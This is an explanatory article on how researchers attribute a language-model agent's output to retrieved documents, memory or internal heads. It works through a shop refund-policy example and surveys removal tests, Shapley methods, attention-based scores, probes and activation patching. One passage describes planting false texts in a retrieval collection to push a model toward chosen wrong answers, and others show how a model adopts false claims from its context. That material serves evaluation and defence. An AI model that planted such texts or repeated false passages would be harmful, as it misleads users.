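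In tests on two question-answering datasets and one news summary dataset, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat both leave-one-out and methods that need less computation, which were based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Both measures used in the tests score how well a method predicts the effect of removing text, so a method could score perfectly without showing which of two identical pages the model read.

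### How often documents repeat each other

Search engines pick documents that match a query, so the documents they return tend to overlap, as the two pages with the same rule do. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in long PDFs with charts and tables, using two benchmarks in which annotators had marked where each answer comes from. One question concerns the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The marked location is a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

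In the first benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had at least one such copy outside the marked location, counting only places that give the same value for the same thing. The rate was highest for financial reports, at 54%, compared with 4% for tutorial slides. The second benchmark is closer to what an agent faces because it supplies 15 retrieved passages and images for each question. For 52% of its questions, at least two of these contained the same required fact. An AI model did the original annotation, and two human reviewers checked part of it. They found that its errors were mostly missed copies, so the real rates are probably higher.

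Yuan and colleagues then covered the marked location and asked the question again. They tested four models, using only questions that the model had answered correctly and for which a copy was present. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with only 20% to 53% when they covered every known copy. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, then, testing the marked location alone would have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the document. The effect was large in all four models, but the researchers used only 25 to 32 questions per model and selected them because they had copies, so these percentages don't estimate how often the error occurs in general.

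ContextCite also did worse when the context contained a copy of the marked passage. The marked passage got about a third of the score that comparable passages got without a copy, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage normally does, so ContextCite had split the credit among them.

The researchers warn against confusing three findings. Removing one passage shows whether that passage was necessary, and removing every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depended on the fact, but neither shows which copy the model used. In the refund case, leave-one-out correctly shows that D1 was unnecessary, and removing D1 and D2 together shows that the refund depended on the 60-day rule. An investigator would have to look inside the model to find out which page the 60-day figure came from.

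The practical remedy is to find the copies first and remove them as a group. Yuan and colleagues automated this. A model writes down the fact in the suspected passage, along with its key words or numbers. The software searches for other passages that might contain the same fact, the model checks each one, and the software hides those that the model confirms. In the three models they compared fully, the share of answers that stayed correct fell from 76–86% to 32–38%. That is 78% of the drop they got with hand-marked copies.

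Simply covering every block that contains the key number lowered the share further, but it hid three times as much of the page. On comparison questions that had no copies, it also changed whether the model was right in 9.5% of cases, against 3.3% for the checked version. Matching on the number alone can cover unrelated text, since "60" in the shop's files might be a number of days on one page and the wattage of a light bulb on another.

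A document can also be redundant because the model learned the same fact in training, and this too makes removal tests less reliable. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used leave-one-out to determine what had caused a claim, and the method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What the tests cost

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model per unit, plus one with the full context, so a context of 100 sentences takes 101 runs. ContextCite takes 32 or more. The runs are independent and can happen at the same time, but this doesn't reduce the total compute. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite uses about 32 times as much compute as generating the original answer, though the same runs can be used for every statement in it.

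AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts for leave-one-out:

- **Caching.** Removing a sentence doesn't affect the keys and values of the tokens before it, so the software can reuse them. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times faster.
- **Working from large to small.** The software removes whole paragraphs first, keeps those that matter most, and tests sentences only within them. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs means about 30 runs instead of 100.
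- **A smaller model.** A model with 8 billion weights reads the large model's answer and does the scoring in its place. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-weight model from the same family, and even a 1-billion-weight model reached 0.88.

Together, these made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so scoring an answer can take a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. But Liu and colleagues designed AttriBoT to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so it also reproduces the zeros for D1 and D2.

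TracLLM uses a similar search to make Shapley values faster to use on long contexts. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits those in half, and repeats until each remaining group is a single text. Wang and colleagues proved that, with exact Shapley values, this search finds all the texts responsible for the output if K is at least the number of such texts and either any one of them is enough to produce the output or all of them are needed.

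TracLLM also averages only the largest of a text's added effects, for example the top 20%, instead of averaging them over all orders. D1 and D2 would then score 0.7 each instead of 0.35, which makes them easier to spot. However, the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they can rank the texts but don't show each text's share of that effect.

To compare methods, Wang and colleagues planted five false texts per question in a large collection of documents, each usually able to produce a chosen wrong answer. A search then returned 50 texts, and each method had to find the planted ones. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the Natural Questions dataset were:

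| Method | Planted texts found | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 32.5 seconds |
| Shapley values, sampled | 82% | 152.2 seconds |
| ContextCite, with 500 removals | 83% | 179.5 seconds |
| Each text alone | 87% | 1.8 seconds |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144.2 seconds |

TracLLM ranked first, but the sufficiency test did nearly as well in about an eightieth of the time. The experiment favors the sufficiency test because one planted text was generally enough to produce the output. For the same reason, it is close to the worst case for leave-one-out. The ranking could be quite different when an answer combines facts from several documents.

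Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use fewer runs by choosing more carefully which units to remove. Their software estimates each unit's weight and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round it draws a plausible set of weights, runs the model with only the units whose drawn weight is positive, and updates the estimates. It therefore tests promising units more often than random removal would. The method needed up to 30% fewer runs for results of similar quality. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the top-1 drop after 40 runs, averaged per token of the answer, was 0.52, against 0.43 for ContextCite. Pan and colleagues caution that the method can settle on the wrong units when the results are noisy, and that the older methods may do better when many runs are allowed.

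*MaxShapley* (2025) also reduces the computation needed for Shapley values, by calculating them from support scores instead of by removing sources. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, after which the exact Shapley values are quick to compute. They divide credit for support fairly and could be useful for paying publishers, but they don't measure whether any source changed the output.

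### Predicting the result from attention

Attention weights set how much information each head takes from each earlier token. A model calculates them every time it runs, so using them to measure which documents mattered takes almost no extra computation, but simple averages of them are unreliable. In the ContextCite experiments, an average over all heads did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but quite badly for Phi-3-mini.

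Heads differ in what they do, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take advantage of this. In one of their examples, a model lists the lengths of a football player's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gives high weight to exactly those numbers in the source text, while two other heads focus on unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

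score(i) = Σ θₕ × (attention from the output to unit i in head h)

The sum is over all heads in all layers. To find the coefficients θ, the researchers randomly remove units from a set of training examples and adjust the coefficients until the scores predict the effects. After that, AT2 can score a new output without any removals. It performed about as well as methods that remove units afresh for every output, with a fraction of the computation. However, it requires access to the model's attention weights, which companies that offer a model only through an API don't normally provide.

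*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to System One models, which are language models turned into classifiers. These models choose from a fixed list of options, such as "refund" and "refuse", without writing any text first. Jevidence learns from leave-one-out scores on about 45,000 training questions. It also uses attention from several positions just before the decision, whereas AT2 used only the last one in this setting. This difference accounted for most of Jevidence's advantage over AT2. Jevidence adds 2% to 7% to the time a decision takes. For models based on Google's Gemma, leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long, and ContextCite with 128 removals took 68 to 88 times as long.

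On 3,279 questions for which people had marked the evidence, Jevidence put a marked passage first 88.9% of the time with one Gemma model, compared with 62.9% for leave-one-out. It may seem odd that a method trained only to imitate leave-one-out should beat it. To explain this, Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions by what happened when they removed the marked passages:

- On some questions, removing a single marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 5 percentage points. Leave-one-out did nearly as well as Jevidence here, trailing by 1.2 points in one model and 4.6 in another.
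- On others, only removing all the marked passages together had that effect.
- On others, unmarked passages also contained the evidence, so removing all the marked ones changed little.
- The remaining questions were mostly ones that the model could answer without the document.

In the last three groups, leave-one-out trailed by 20 to 30 points in the first model and by 34 to 42 in the second.

These figures measure agreement with people about which passages are relevant to the question. Cheng and colleagues say they are looking for relevance rather than influence on the model, so Jevidence's lead doesn't make it a better guide to causes. If a model answers from what it learned in training, a leave-one-out score near zero is causally correct, and a method that highlights a passage anyway helps the reader check the answer. Jevidence can also find the correct evidence when the model's answer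 is wrong. Suppose the agent refuses a refund because it misread a 30-day exchange period as the refund period. Jevidence might well point to the 60-day rule in D1, which would help a customer dispute the refusal but could send the developer to the wrong page.

### Choosing the units

The right size for a unit depends on how the investigator will use the result. A developer who can edit or delete pages can treat each document as one unit, which also keeps the number of runs low. Someone checking a specific claim will want each sentence to be a unit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words, but ContextCite's predictions became less accurate. They suggest that an output may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

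Small units also create more redundancy. If D1 mentions the 60-day rule in its summary and again in its third paragraph, removing either sentence alone may have no effect, while removing D1 removes both.

The units should cover more than the search results. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) divides the whole prompt into units, including the lines of the system prompt and the user's question.

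The agent's own earlier text can hide a document's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the investigator tests only the second sentence, the first stays in the input, and the model can work out the age from it even after the source is removed. Likewise, if the shop's agent has already written that 45 is less than 60, removing D1 and D2 may barely affect the refund. The investigator can remove the reasoning too, or let the model write it again without the documents. AT2's developers also treat sentences of a model's reasoning as separate units, which shows the ones the final answer relied on.

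### Deleting or replacing

Deleting text can do more than remove the information in it. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, one sentence places John in Boston, the next places Charlie in New York, and the third is about the trips that "he" makes to San Francisco. If you delete the sentence about Charlie, "he" seems to refer to John, which changes the meaning of the third sentence. Deleting a whole document causes fewer such problems, but it can leave a gap in the numbering of the search results or a reference to a missing page. If no results remain, the agent may search again or apologize, which could by itself lower the probability of a refund.

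Using a placeholder avoids some of this. Yuan and colleagues replaced the hidden lines with the word "masked" in brackets for a model that reads plain text, and drew gray boxes over them on images of pages. They also covered random lines of the same total area to see how much of the effect came from damaging the page. This changed between 4% and 10% of the answers, far fewer than covering all copies of the fact. The same check works for deletion. If removing D3, or some other irrelevant text of similar length, lowers the probability of a refund as much as removing both policy pages does, the drop from removing the policy pages is weak evidence that the 60-day rule affected the output.

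The investigator can also replace the fact with a different one. For the developer who is about to shorten the refund period, this is the most direct test, since the context stays natural and the change is the one that the shop is going to make. It takes four versions of the context:

| Period in D1 | Period in D2 | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 60 days | How often the agent grants this refund now |
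| 30 days | 60 days | Whether editing the policy alone is enough |
| 60 days | 30 days | Whether editing the FAQ page alone is enough |
| 30 days | 30 days | Whether the agent follows the documents at all |

The two middle versions put D1 and D2 in conflict. If the agent follows D1 in both, it prefers the policy page when the two disagree. That is useful to know before an edit, but it doesn't prove the agent took the figure from D1 on the day they agreed. The last version differs from deleting both pages because it gives the model a reason to refuse. A model that grants 20% of such refunds with no policy in its context might grant almost none after reading a 30-day rule.

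All of this assumes that the investigator can get the probability of a fixed output. Many commercial APIs give log-probabilities for text the model has just written, but typically not for text the user supplies. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model write a new answer after each removal and measuring how closely its wording matches the original.

For an action, it is simpler to run each version many times and count the refunds. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, 20 runs of each version would give about 18 and 4 refunds, a clear difference. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.85 at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need nearly 700 runs of each version.

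## Telling what the model read from what it remembered

Removing a document from the context does not change the model's weights, so it may barely change the output if the model learned the same facts in training. Suppose the shop's refund policy has been on the web for years and the model learned it. The probability of a refund without documents is then 0.88 instead of 0.2, and adding the policy pages raises it only to 0.9.

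| | Model doesn't know the policy | Model knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a refund without documents | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Probability with D1, D2 or both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of D1 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Shapley value of D2 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Shapley value of D3 | 0 | 0 |

The text of D1 and D2 hasn't changed, yet they now score almost the same as D3, the note on shipping times. Removing D1 and D2 together solved the problem of duplicate pages, but here it lowers the probability by only 0.02. An investigator who can only count refunds would need about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small. A low score can therefore mean either that a document is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

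### Planting knowledge in a model

Outsiders rarely know what a model learned in training, so Trinh and colleagues taught models the material themselves. They fine-tuned (trained further) three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on cybersecurity texts. On multiple-choice questions answered without documents, Llama's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. The team could then score the same passages for the same question before and after the model had learned the material.

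Their test set, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions. For each question, they retrieved three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from a similar collection kept out of the fine-tuning. They shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one document, recording where each passage came from.

They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and a fourth method, TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for the context. All four ranked the passages quite differently after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56. The scores of the three methods that use the output's probability also shifted downward, as they do in the refund case, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

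The researchers then checked whether the scores could show which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. They kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without documents but the original model could not. Roughly, they counted low-scoring passages as ones the model already knew and high-scoring passages as new. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

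This result is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because the correct labels record which collection a passage came from, not whether the model used it. The fine-tuned model could answer all of these questions without any passage, so removing a new passage might well change as little as removing a familiar one. Even a method that measured causes perfectly could therefore score close to 0.5. But the result is a good reason not to take a low score for a passage as a sign that the model learned it in training.

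Trinh and colleagues also object to the usual ways of grading these methods. The top-1 drop nearly repeats the leave-one-out calculation, and LDS measures how well a method makes the same predictions that ContextCite's formula is fitted to make. ContextCite had the highest LDS for every model on all five datasets they tried. A method that still credited a passage the model already knew would score badly on both measures, because removing that passage changes almost nothing.

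The researchers' own measure tests whether the top-ranked passages help the original model, which lacks the planted knowledge, to answer correctly, and combines this with how stable the ranking is after fine-tuning. TracLLM did best on average. The methods ranked differently under the older measures, particularly for the Qwen models, but the researchers used different datasets for the two comparisons, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

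### Should a known passage keep its score?

The stability part of that measure is based on Trinh and colleagues' premise that a useful passage should keep its score after the model learns its content.

Someone who is asking only about causes can reject this. Once the model has learned the policy, the refund depends less on D1 and D2. For a developer who wants to know what would happen if both pages disappeared, the low scores give the right impression and the old ones would be misleading. The unstable rankings may be correct too. A model probably learns some passages better than others, so their effects should shrink by different amounts and can change order. When every effect is close to zero, small accidental differences can decide which passage comes first.

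The premise makes more sense for someone choosing evidence to show a customer. But that person needs to know whether D1 supports the message, which they can check by comparing the two, without measuring any effect on a model.

### Running the agent without documents

The simplest way to tell an irrelevant document from one whose contents the model already knew is to run the agent with no retrieved documents. In the refund case, the agent without them pays 20% of the time if the model doesn't know the policy and 88% of the time if it does, and 20 runs would normally be enough to show the difference.

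A high refund rate doesn't prove that the model knows the policy, though. The system prompt, the customer's message and any memory notes are still in the context, and one of them may contain the rule. The model may also tend to grant refunds to anyone. To check these possibilities, the investigator can remove the memory notes and repeat the test with an invented shop. If the agent grants refunds 88% of the time for the real shop and 20% for the invented one, the model has probably learned something about the real shop. If the rate is 88% for both, the cause is more likely a general tendency to grant refunds.

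The age of a fact is a poor substitute for this test. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested five models, without giving them any documents, on 1,825 questions about dated news events from before their training cutoffs. The models got between 41% and 78% right. A model may therefore recall a fact that was public before its cutoff, but quite often it can't.

A model that answers wrongly may still know something about the right answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that some small models almost never produced the right name when asked for a book's author or a company's founder, yet tended to prefer it to a random wrong name. Their accuracy in choosing between the two never fell below 50%, but guessing would also give 50%, so the knowledge may be slight in some cases. Measuring the probability of the original answer can detect such partial knowledge, which an investigator would miss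 by reading only the model's output.

Telling the model to use only the documents or only its own knowledge doesn't separate the two sources either. In *Task Matters* (2025), models did worse on tasks that needed only the documents when the documents contradicted what the models had learned. They also did worse on tasks that needed only their own knowledge when a passage contradicted it, despite instructions not to use the passage.

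Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the facts. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,000 small worlds for testing search agents, each with 19 to 29 documents containing fictional names, dates and relationships that a model could hardly have learned in training. *SynthWorlds* (2025) presents the same material twice, once with real names and once with made-up ones, so the difference in performance measures what memory adds. *MemoReason* (2026) also pairs factual documents with fictitious ones. Models got the factual version right and the fictitious one wrong more often than the reverse, so a test on familiar documents can overstate how well a model reads.

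A shop could do the same with a copy of its files under another name. This would show how well the agent reads a policy it hasn't seen before, but not where it got the 60-day figure in the original run, when it could draw on both the pages and its memory.

### Giving the model a document that contradicts its knowledge

An investigator can also change a fact in a document so that it contradicts what the model remembers. This requires first running the model without documents to see what it answers from memory, and running it with an unrelated document of the same length to see how much any added text affects its answer.

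Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B on 113 questions. When the passage agreed with the model's own answer, the model gave that answer 99% of the time. The other passages had these effects:

| Passage | Gave its own answer | Gave the passage's answer | Gave another response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the model | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Contradicts the model, reworded | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
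| Contradicts the model, shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Supports both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |
| Unrelated | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

Rewording the passage made little difference, while shuffling it halved its influence, so the model was responding to the content and not just to the presence of extra text. How often the model followed the contradictory passage also depended on the questions. On a different set, the same model did so 94% of the time.

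How a document presents a claim also affects whether a model follows it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims, such as that grass is purple. Qwen2.5 7B followed such claims 90% of the time when they were presented as "definitely" true and 14% of the time when they were presented as an "unverified rumor". An investigator who edits D1 should therefore keep its tone, heading and apparent source.

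The instructions in the prompt can matter just as much. Lai and Huang gave models passages containing a planted false answer. OpenAI's o4-mini adopted the false answer 33.9% of the time when the prompt let it weigh the passage against its own knowledge. When the prompt instead told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain, the rate was 87.0% on the same questions and passages. So the result of such a test on a deployed agent is informative only if the investigator keeps the agent's real system prompt.

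### Why following a conflicting document doesn't settle the matter

Suppose the shop's agent answers "60 days" without documents, and "30 days" when both policy pages give the period as 30 days. It is tempting to conclude that the agent was reading the pages all along. But two agents that work quite differently would behave in the same way:

| Context | An agent that copies the documents whenever it has them | An agent that uses its memory unless the documents disagree |
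|---|---|---|
| Pages with a 60-day rule | 60, from the pages | 60, from memory |
| Pages with a 30-day rule | 30, from the pages | 30, from the pages |
| No documents | 60, from memory | 60, from memory |

The agents give the same answers in every row and differ only in where "60" came from in the original run. Yu and colleagues also point out that a conflict shows whether a model follows changed evidence but doesn't identify the source of its earlier answer. A contradiction can also change how the model proceeds, so the edited run may not resemble the original.

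In FutureBench, Lai and Huang looked at 877 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly under the permissive prompt, whether the passage was true or false. Under the stricter prompt, on 195 of these questions, the model gave the false answer when the passage was false and declined to answer when it was true. One of them was about a caucus that two members of Congress tried to form in 2021. The model repeated the wrong name when the passage contained it, but abstained when the passage had the right name. Testing only the false passage would therefore have given a wrong picture of how the model handled the true one.

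If the agent still answers 60 days when the edited page has a 30-day rule, it is just as risky to conclude that it answered from memory before the edit. It may have read the figure from the original page. *Task Matters* found that models fall back on their own knowledge more often when a passage is less plausible, so the agent may have ignored the edit because it was hard to believe.

The test is still useful for deciding what to do about the agent. If the agent usually grants the refund with the original pages, the two tests together can give four results:

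| Refunds without documents | Refunds with a 30-day rule in both pages | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Rare | The refund depended on the 60-day rule in the pages |
| Common | Rare | The pages can overrule the agent's default, but the source of the original figure remains unknown |
| Common | Common | The refund didn't depend on the rule in the pages |
| Rare | Common | The agent may treat any policy page as permission |

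In the first two cases, the developer about to shorten the refund period can expect the edit to work. Only an auditor who needs to know where the figure came from on that day has to investigate further.

### Probing internal states

The two agents in the example produce the same text, so any difference between them must be inside the model. Researchers can look for that difference with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict a label, in this case whether an answer came from the context or from memory.

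An earlier probe, in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), used prompts that contradicted the model's knowledge. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that this mixes up two things, where an answer comes from and how a model resolves a conflict. They wanted training examples with only one possible source, so they built a dataset called AttriWiki from Wikipedia passages:

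1. They chose a name in a passage and asked the model for it in three different ways, without the passage.
2. If the model produced the name at least once, they deleted it from the passage, so that the model could complete the text only from memory.
3. If the model never produced the name, they left it in the passage, so that the model had to read it there.
4. They recorded the residual stream in every layer as the model wrote its completion.

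This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The main probe takes a weighted average of the vectors from all layers and turns it into a probability:

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

p(memory) = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Here h₁ to h_L are the vectors from the layers, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the layer weights α, the vector w and the constant b. The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contains some of the information needed to tell the cases apart, but far from all of it.

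The probe was also 92% to 99% accurate on two other question sets, without further training. But every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer, and the questions in the other had none, so a probe that merely detected passages would have done well on both. To check for this, Brink and colleagues paired facts that the model knew with unrelated passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

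A harder version used unrelated passages in which the right answer happened to appear. The score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to chance. On prompts that contradicted the model's knowledge, the main probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier probe.

In the refund case, the document and the memory agree, and either would be enough to produce the answer. Brink and colleagues' probe pointed to the context in 87.1% of such cases, which they take as a sign that models tend to use the context rather than memory. Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* by intervening in the internal calculations of Llama and Phi models. But nobody knows the correct labels for these answers, and the probe's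 training examples never included a case with both sources. The unrelated passages showed that the probe can be misled when the answer merely appears in the context, as it does here, so the 87.1% could partly reflect probe error. The probe also has to choose one source, although both may have raised the probability of the same word.

Each model also needs its own probe, which often has to be retrained when the model is. Brink and colleagues trained only on names and deliberately left out numbers and dates, so they never tested anything like "60 days". They also report that the method struggles with text without a clear name, which would include many of an agent's decisions.

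A probe can also detect information that has little influence on the answer. Shih and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal vectors that almost perfectly separated confident claims from rumors, even on a type of question they hadn't used to find it. Shifting the vectors along that direction in any single layer changed how often the model followed the context by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the wording moved it by 45 to 49 points. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it has found how a document affected the output.

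### Checking for traces of training exposure

Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM) compares the model's internal states with and without the document. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) introduced it in May, in an earlier paper also called *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They named it after reality monitoring, the psychological term for how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined.

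CRM runs the model twice and subtracts one set of internal vectors from the other. In each selected layer ℓ, it reduces the difference to one number:

shift(ℓ) = v(ℓ) · [h(ℓ, with the document) − h(ℓ, without it)]

where v(ℓ) is the direction in which these differences vary most across a sample of documents. A simple classifier then uses the shifts, along with a few measures of how the output changed, to predict whether the document was in the model's training data. If it was, the model could have recalled its content.

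The tests covered nine models and used Wikipedia passages, treating older ones as training data and newer ones as unseen. Each method was measured by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training passage higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. CRM reached 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached 0.55 to 0.60.

The labels are a serious weakness. The "unseen" passages date from after February 2018, but the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in the test came out years later and were probably trained on much of that text too. Splitting by date also makes the two groups differ in content. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that one can often sort such datasets by date without using the model. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), a probability-based test scored close to 0.7 on a Wikipedia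 dataset split by date and about 0.5 when both groups came from the same distribution.

CRM similarly collapsed on a benchmark called MIMIR, where its AUC was between 0.485 and 0.552, which is about chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR taking its training documents and its unseen documents from different collections, which they say hides the signal. This is hard to accept, because a difference between collections should normally make the groups easier to tell apart. It also conflicts with the paper that introduced MIMIR, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which describes taking both groups from the same sources, within the training and test portions of a large text collection called the Pile. By that description, MIMIR is a fairer test than the Wikipedia passages, and CRM failed it. The failure isn't conclusive,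 though, because the labels are reliable only for models trained on the Pile's training portion and not on its test portion, and nobody has shown that this is true of the three models tested.

The October paper by Yu and colleagues largely settles the question for small models. They used five Pythia models, whose training data order is public, so they could verify which passages each model had already trained on. The AUC of the shifts was 0.505 to 0.510. It was 0.508 for a larger model, OLMo 2 7B, but that test was too small to rule out a weak signal. Other methods do no better with verified labels. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), none was significantly above chance on Pythia models of the same sizes.

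In the October experiments, the size of the change in Llama's internal states did predict which answer it would give when a passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for ContextCite. In these conflicts, though, the answer itself already shows whether Llama followed the passage or its stored knowledge.

Even a perfect test of training exposure wouldn't identify the source of a particular answer, and Yu and colleagues state that CRM does not certify that source. A model can answer by reading a document that it also saw in training. It can also recall the same facts from similar texts, even if it never saw the document itself in training. In the refund case, proof that the shop's policy was in the training data would show only that the model might have remembered it, and the 88% refund rate without documents is already better evidence of that.

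## Following the information inside the model

Removal tests can't show whether the 60-day figure came from D1 or D2. If the model copied the figure, one or more attention heads carried it from a page to the place where the model wrote "60". An investigator with the model's weights can look for those heads and interfere with them. Probes for knowledge source only read the model's internal vectors, while causal tests change the vectors and measure the effect on the output.

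### Copying a value from one run into another

The standard technique is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. An activation is any value that the model computes on the way to its output, such as what one head adds to the residual stream at one token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that would go like this in the refund case:

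1. Write two inputs that match token for token except in the fact of interest. In the first, D1 and D2 both give the refund period as 60 days. In the second, both give it as 30 days. The order is 45 days old in each.
2. Run the model on the first input and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the second input, but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
4. Measure how far this moves the output toward that of the first run.
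5. Repeat for every component worth testing.

For the measurement, researchers usually compare two competing tokens, which here could be "refund" and "refuse":

d = log p("refund") − log p("refuse")

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, convert such differences into a normalized score:

score = (d patched − d corrupted) / (d clean − d corrupted)

The clean run shows the behavior under study, and the corrupted run does not. Suppose d is 4 in the clean 60-day run and −2 in the corrupted 30-day run. After the investigator copies one head's output from the 60-day run into the 30-day run, d rises to 1. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so copying that output restored half of the difference in d between the runs.

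The choice of inputs determines which components the test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Swapping in activations from a sentence about the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian translation instead locates the ones that deal with the language. In the refund case, the test would miss any component that recognizes the message as a refund request, because both inputs contain the same request.

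Patching also takes many runs. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each of them once takes 1,024 runs, and testing them at each token takes far more. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which describe how d responds to very small changes:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of d

But a patch can be a large change, so the estimate goes wrong where the model's response isn't linear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) judges these estimates against ordinary patching and describes a method that uses a few exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates.

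### Restoring a behavior and breaking it

The procedure above tries to restore the refund in a run where the model would have refused it. An investigator can also work in the other direction, copying values from the 30-day run into the 60-day run to see which of them break the refund. Restoring tests whether a component is sufficient, and breaking tests whether it is necessary. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, neither result implies the other. Suppose that two heads, A and B, both feed the decision:

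| | Restoring A alone | Breaking A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Brings the refund back | Has no effect |
| Both heads are needed | Has no effect | Stops the refund |

Leave-one-out and testing each document alone disagree in the same way and for the same reason. Redundancy also occurs inside models. When researchers disable an attention head that normally does a task, a normally idle backup head may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a breaking test would have shown only about 30% of the first head's contribution.

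A variant called path patching avoids this problem by letting a change reach only one target, such as the final output, while everything else keeps its value from the original run. A backup head then receives no changed input and stays inactive. Halpern's definition of an actual cause similarly lets an investigator hold other facts fixed as they actually were.

Path patching could also help show whether the "60" in the refund message came from D1 or D2. The investigator would find the heads that feed the "60", replace only what they take from D1 with the matching values from the 30-day run, and then do the same for D2. If only the first replacement makes "60" much less likely, the model probably copied the figure from D1. But D2 comes after D1 in the context, so other heads may already have carried information from D1 into D2's tokens. The heads may also attend to the agent's own reasoning,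 in which case the investigator has to repeat the test on the sentence where the figure first appeared.

Restoring can mislead too, because a late component has already received the results of earlier ones, and copying it also copies their effects. If you copy the whole residual stream at the last token of the last layer, the model will always produce the refund again, but you won't learn where the figure came from.

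Mixing two runs can also put the model into a state that would never arise normally. *reward-lens* (2026) warns of this especially in tests that replace activations with zeros. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence is strong when patching a set of components restores the behavior, disabling them destroys it, and both effects hold on examples the researchers hadn't used before.

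### Heads that copy from the context

Some attention heads specialize in copying text from the context. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, call a head a retrieval head at a given moment if it meets two conditions:

- the token with the highest attention weight in that head lies in the passage that contains the answer;
- the model is about to write that same token.

The researchers hid a string of characters in a long document and asked the models for it. The string was random, so the models couldn't have learned it in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 attention heads met both conditions at any one step, but 238 different heads met them at some point. The set changed quickly, and of the heads retrieving at either of two neighboring tokens, only about 28% on average were retrieving at both.

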